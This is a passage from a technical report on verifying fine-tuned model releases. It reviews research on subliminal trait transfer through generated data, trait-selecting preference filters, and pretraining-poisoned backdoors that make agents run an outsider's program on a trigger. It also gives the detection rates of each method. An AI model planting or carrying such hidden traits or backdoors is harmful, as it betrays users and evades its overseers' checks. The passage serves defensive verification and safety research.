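Many fine-tuning datasets consist of text that another model wrote, and such text can carry a trait that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the model's answers named the wolf as its favorite animal. After fine-tuning on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the share was 50.4% when training and testing both used the model's default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation), and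 97.9% when both used a different one.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It nearly vanished when they removed the system prompt used in the student's training, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. However, later experiments with far more data and better-tuned learning rates produced the effect with full fine-tuning too.

Ordinary answers can carry traits, as number sequences can. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues told a teacher model to favor, for example, the United Kingdom while answering everyday questions briefly. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to it. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the remaining answers minus a random tenth, named the United Kingdom in 50% of its replies to questions about its favorites. When another model paraphrased every answer before training, the figure was still 44%. Even a language model told about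 the target and the method flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. A classifier trained on real poisoned examples stopped only one of four attacks.

Here the effect depended on the share of affected examples rather than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Datasets written largely by one model, which are common in fine-tuning, are therefore the greater concern. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

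The way a publisher filters data can have a similar effect. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started from existing preference pairs. For a trait described by a system prompt $s$, they scored each answer $r$ to a prompt $p$ by

$$\Delta = \log \Pr[r \mid s, p] - \log \Pr[r \mid p],$$

which is how much more likely the answer becomes when the model has the system prompt. They kept the pairs in which the preferred answer's score exceeded the rejected one's by the most. Each pair favors the trait only slightly, but the small effects add up. In one case, a model trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish, although the original data contained no Spanish. A verifier who receives only the filtered file can't see this kind of selection, so the manifest should also include the original pool and the filtering code.

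The declared data also gives the verifier a way to look for such traits. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, keep the base weights $\theta_0$ fixed and look for the system prompt $s$ that makes the dataset's answers $y_i$ to its prompts $x_i$ most likely:

$$\min_s\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\theta_0}(y_i \mid x_i, s).$$

If one hidden instruction shaped all the answers, that instruction should give the lowest value. The program first optimizes a string of numbers in place of the prompt, then has the model put it into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. On number sequences from teacher models that favoured one of four animals, 18 of 20 runs produced a readable prompt naming the right animal. Seven common prompt-optimization methods never produced one. The method also found traits in filtered preference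 data. Each dataset had a single planted trait, so a mixture of text from many sources may be harder to search.

### A base model that was already altered

A faithful re-run starts from the same base as the publisher's run, so it inherits any flaws in that base. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then gave them clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The poisoned text trained the models to download and run an outsider's program when a file path contained a certain company's name. After all the later training, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts containing such a path. It never did so on ordinary command-line requests, and its general benchmark scores matched those of a clean model.

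The backdoor was in the base model but barely visible before fine-tuning, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor rate was already 92.0%. A verifier who found the behavior in the fine-tune but not in the base would naturally but wrongly blame the fine-tuning data.

An attacker can also design a base model so that fine-tuning triggers the behavior. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, prepared a version of Microsoft's small model Phi-2 that inserted an advertisement in 0.3% of its answers. The rate rose to 65.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on a public mathematics dataset, but only to 0.6% after fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset. To check whether the base causes the behavior, the verifier can fine-tune it on several unrelated clean datasets and look for the same behavior in each resulting model.

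Further clean training sometimes weakens a backdoor, but not reliably. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' tests, the attack still worked every time after training on thousands of clean examples. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained a known backdoor into the model and then removed it, two steps that an ordinary fine-tune doesn't include. Adding the known backdoor erased about 56% of the original, unknown backdoors, and removing it erased almost all the others.

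The hash check rules out an altered copy that someone else uploaded under the base model's name. It doesn't help if the base model's developer is dishonest or unknowingly collected poisoned text from the web.

### What a match makes possible

After a bitwise match, any hidden behaviour in the checkpoint must come from the declared base, data or recipe. The verifier can therefore inspect text and code instead of searching billions of weights that nobody can interpret. The manifest's 40,000 conversations contain about 15 million words, which would take one person roughly 1,000 hours to read. A team could read them all, and a computer can search them in seconds for repeated phrases, web addresses or commands that don't belong.

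If some conversations look suspicious, the verifier can also retrain without them and see whether the behavior disappears. Retraining takes 27 minutes for this adapter. Removing examples by source or content is better than halving the dataset at random. If a backdoor takes about 100 poisoned examples to implant and the dataset has only about that many, each random half would contain about 50, and training on either half might not produce the behavior. This method only works if the verifier has already seen the behavior. If the behavior depends on an unknown trigger, reading the data may be the only practical way to find it.

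### How much a mismatch proves

With ordinary training software, honest releases also fail a hash comparison, so a failure says almost nothing about the publisher. Let $q$ be the share of publishers who tamper with their models and $f$ the share of honest releases that fail the check. If tampered releases always fail, then

$$\Pr(\text{tampering} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)f}.$$

Suppose the probability of tampering before the re-run, $q$, is 2%, and a tampered release always produces a mismatch. If every honest release also produces one, the probability of tampering after a mismatch is still 2%. If the publisher used deterministic software and supplied a complete manifest, perhaps only 5% of honest releases would mismatch because of some overlooked setting. A mismatch would then raise the probability of tampering to 29%, which is enough to justify questioning the publisher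 but not accusing them.

The case against the published description is stronger if several re-runs, preferably by different people on different machines, end close to one another and far from the release. Noise can't explain that pattern, but a mistake in the manifest can, because everyone who follows the same wrong manifest gets the same wrong result. The repeat of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B showed this pattern only because the model card named the wrong base. Such a gap shows that the published description is wrong, but it doesn't show that anyone intended to deceive.

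Other facts make an innocent explanation less likely:

- The publisher can't reproduce the file either, using the original machines and scripts.
- The first steps match a log that the publisher released, and a sudden difference appears later without a restart or a change of settings.
- The unexplained part of the update resembles a known model or the effect of training on a particular undeclared dataset. Nex-AGI's complaint about Rio 3.5 was persuasive for this reason.
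- The release does something on certain inputs that none of the re-runs do.

The last of these is the most relevant to hidden behavior, and even inexact re-runs help with it. They show what the declared training normally produces, so the verifier can give the release and the re-runs the same large set of prompts and study the cases where only the release answers differently. Open questions can reveal a lot about a trait that is always active. When Draganov and colleagues questioned their models directly, a judging model found something wrong in every test of the ordinary attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. Detection was much worse for traits that depended on a trigger, so a comparison that finds nothing is only weak reassurance.

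### Using one's own re-run

A verifier who has the base model, the data and the recipe can also discard the released file and use the model from the re-run. Edits to the published weights, or training on undeclared data, then can't affect the model they use. The verifier doesn't need the publisher's seeds, GPU type or library versions, because the new model has to work well but doesn't have to match the released one.

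| Source of a hidden behavior | Does a bitwise match rule it out? | Does using one's own re-run avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data, or an edit after training | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful examples in the declared data | No | No |
| Order or seed chosen for its effect | No | Very probably, with a new seed and a standard shuffle |
| Trait passed on through generated text | No | No |
| Altered base model | No | No |

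Retraining with a new seed is unlikely to remove a trait that came from the training text. Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the data affected the strength of the trait much more than the seed used in training. However, a user who re-runs the training can leave out examples from a source they don't trust, which isn't possible with a finished checkpoint.

If the adapter is small, a user who only wants a working model and is willing to test it can use the retrained adapter without verifying the published one. The user has to run new tests because the publisher's scores and safety evaluations are for different weights. The user may also have to train more than once, because an unlucky seed can lower the scores by several points, as it did in the Greek fine-tunes.

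Verification is still needed when the question is about the released file itself, for example in a dispute over who trained it or when a product already uses it. It also saves compute when a fine-tune took a lot of compute to train and has many users. If 1,000 users each repeated a run the size of Open-R1's, they would use about 340,000 GPU-hours, but they could all rely on one trustworthy check instead.
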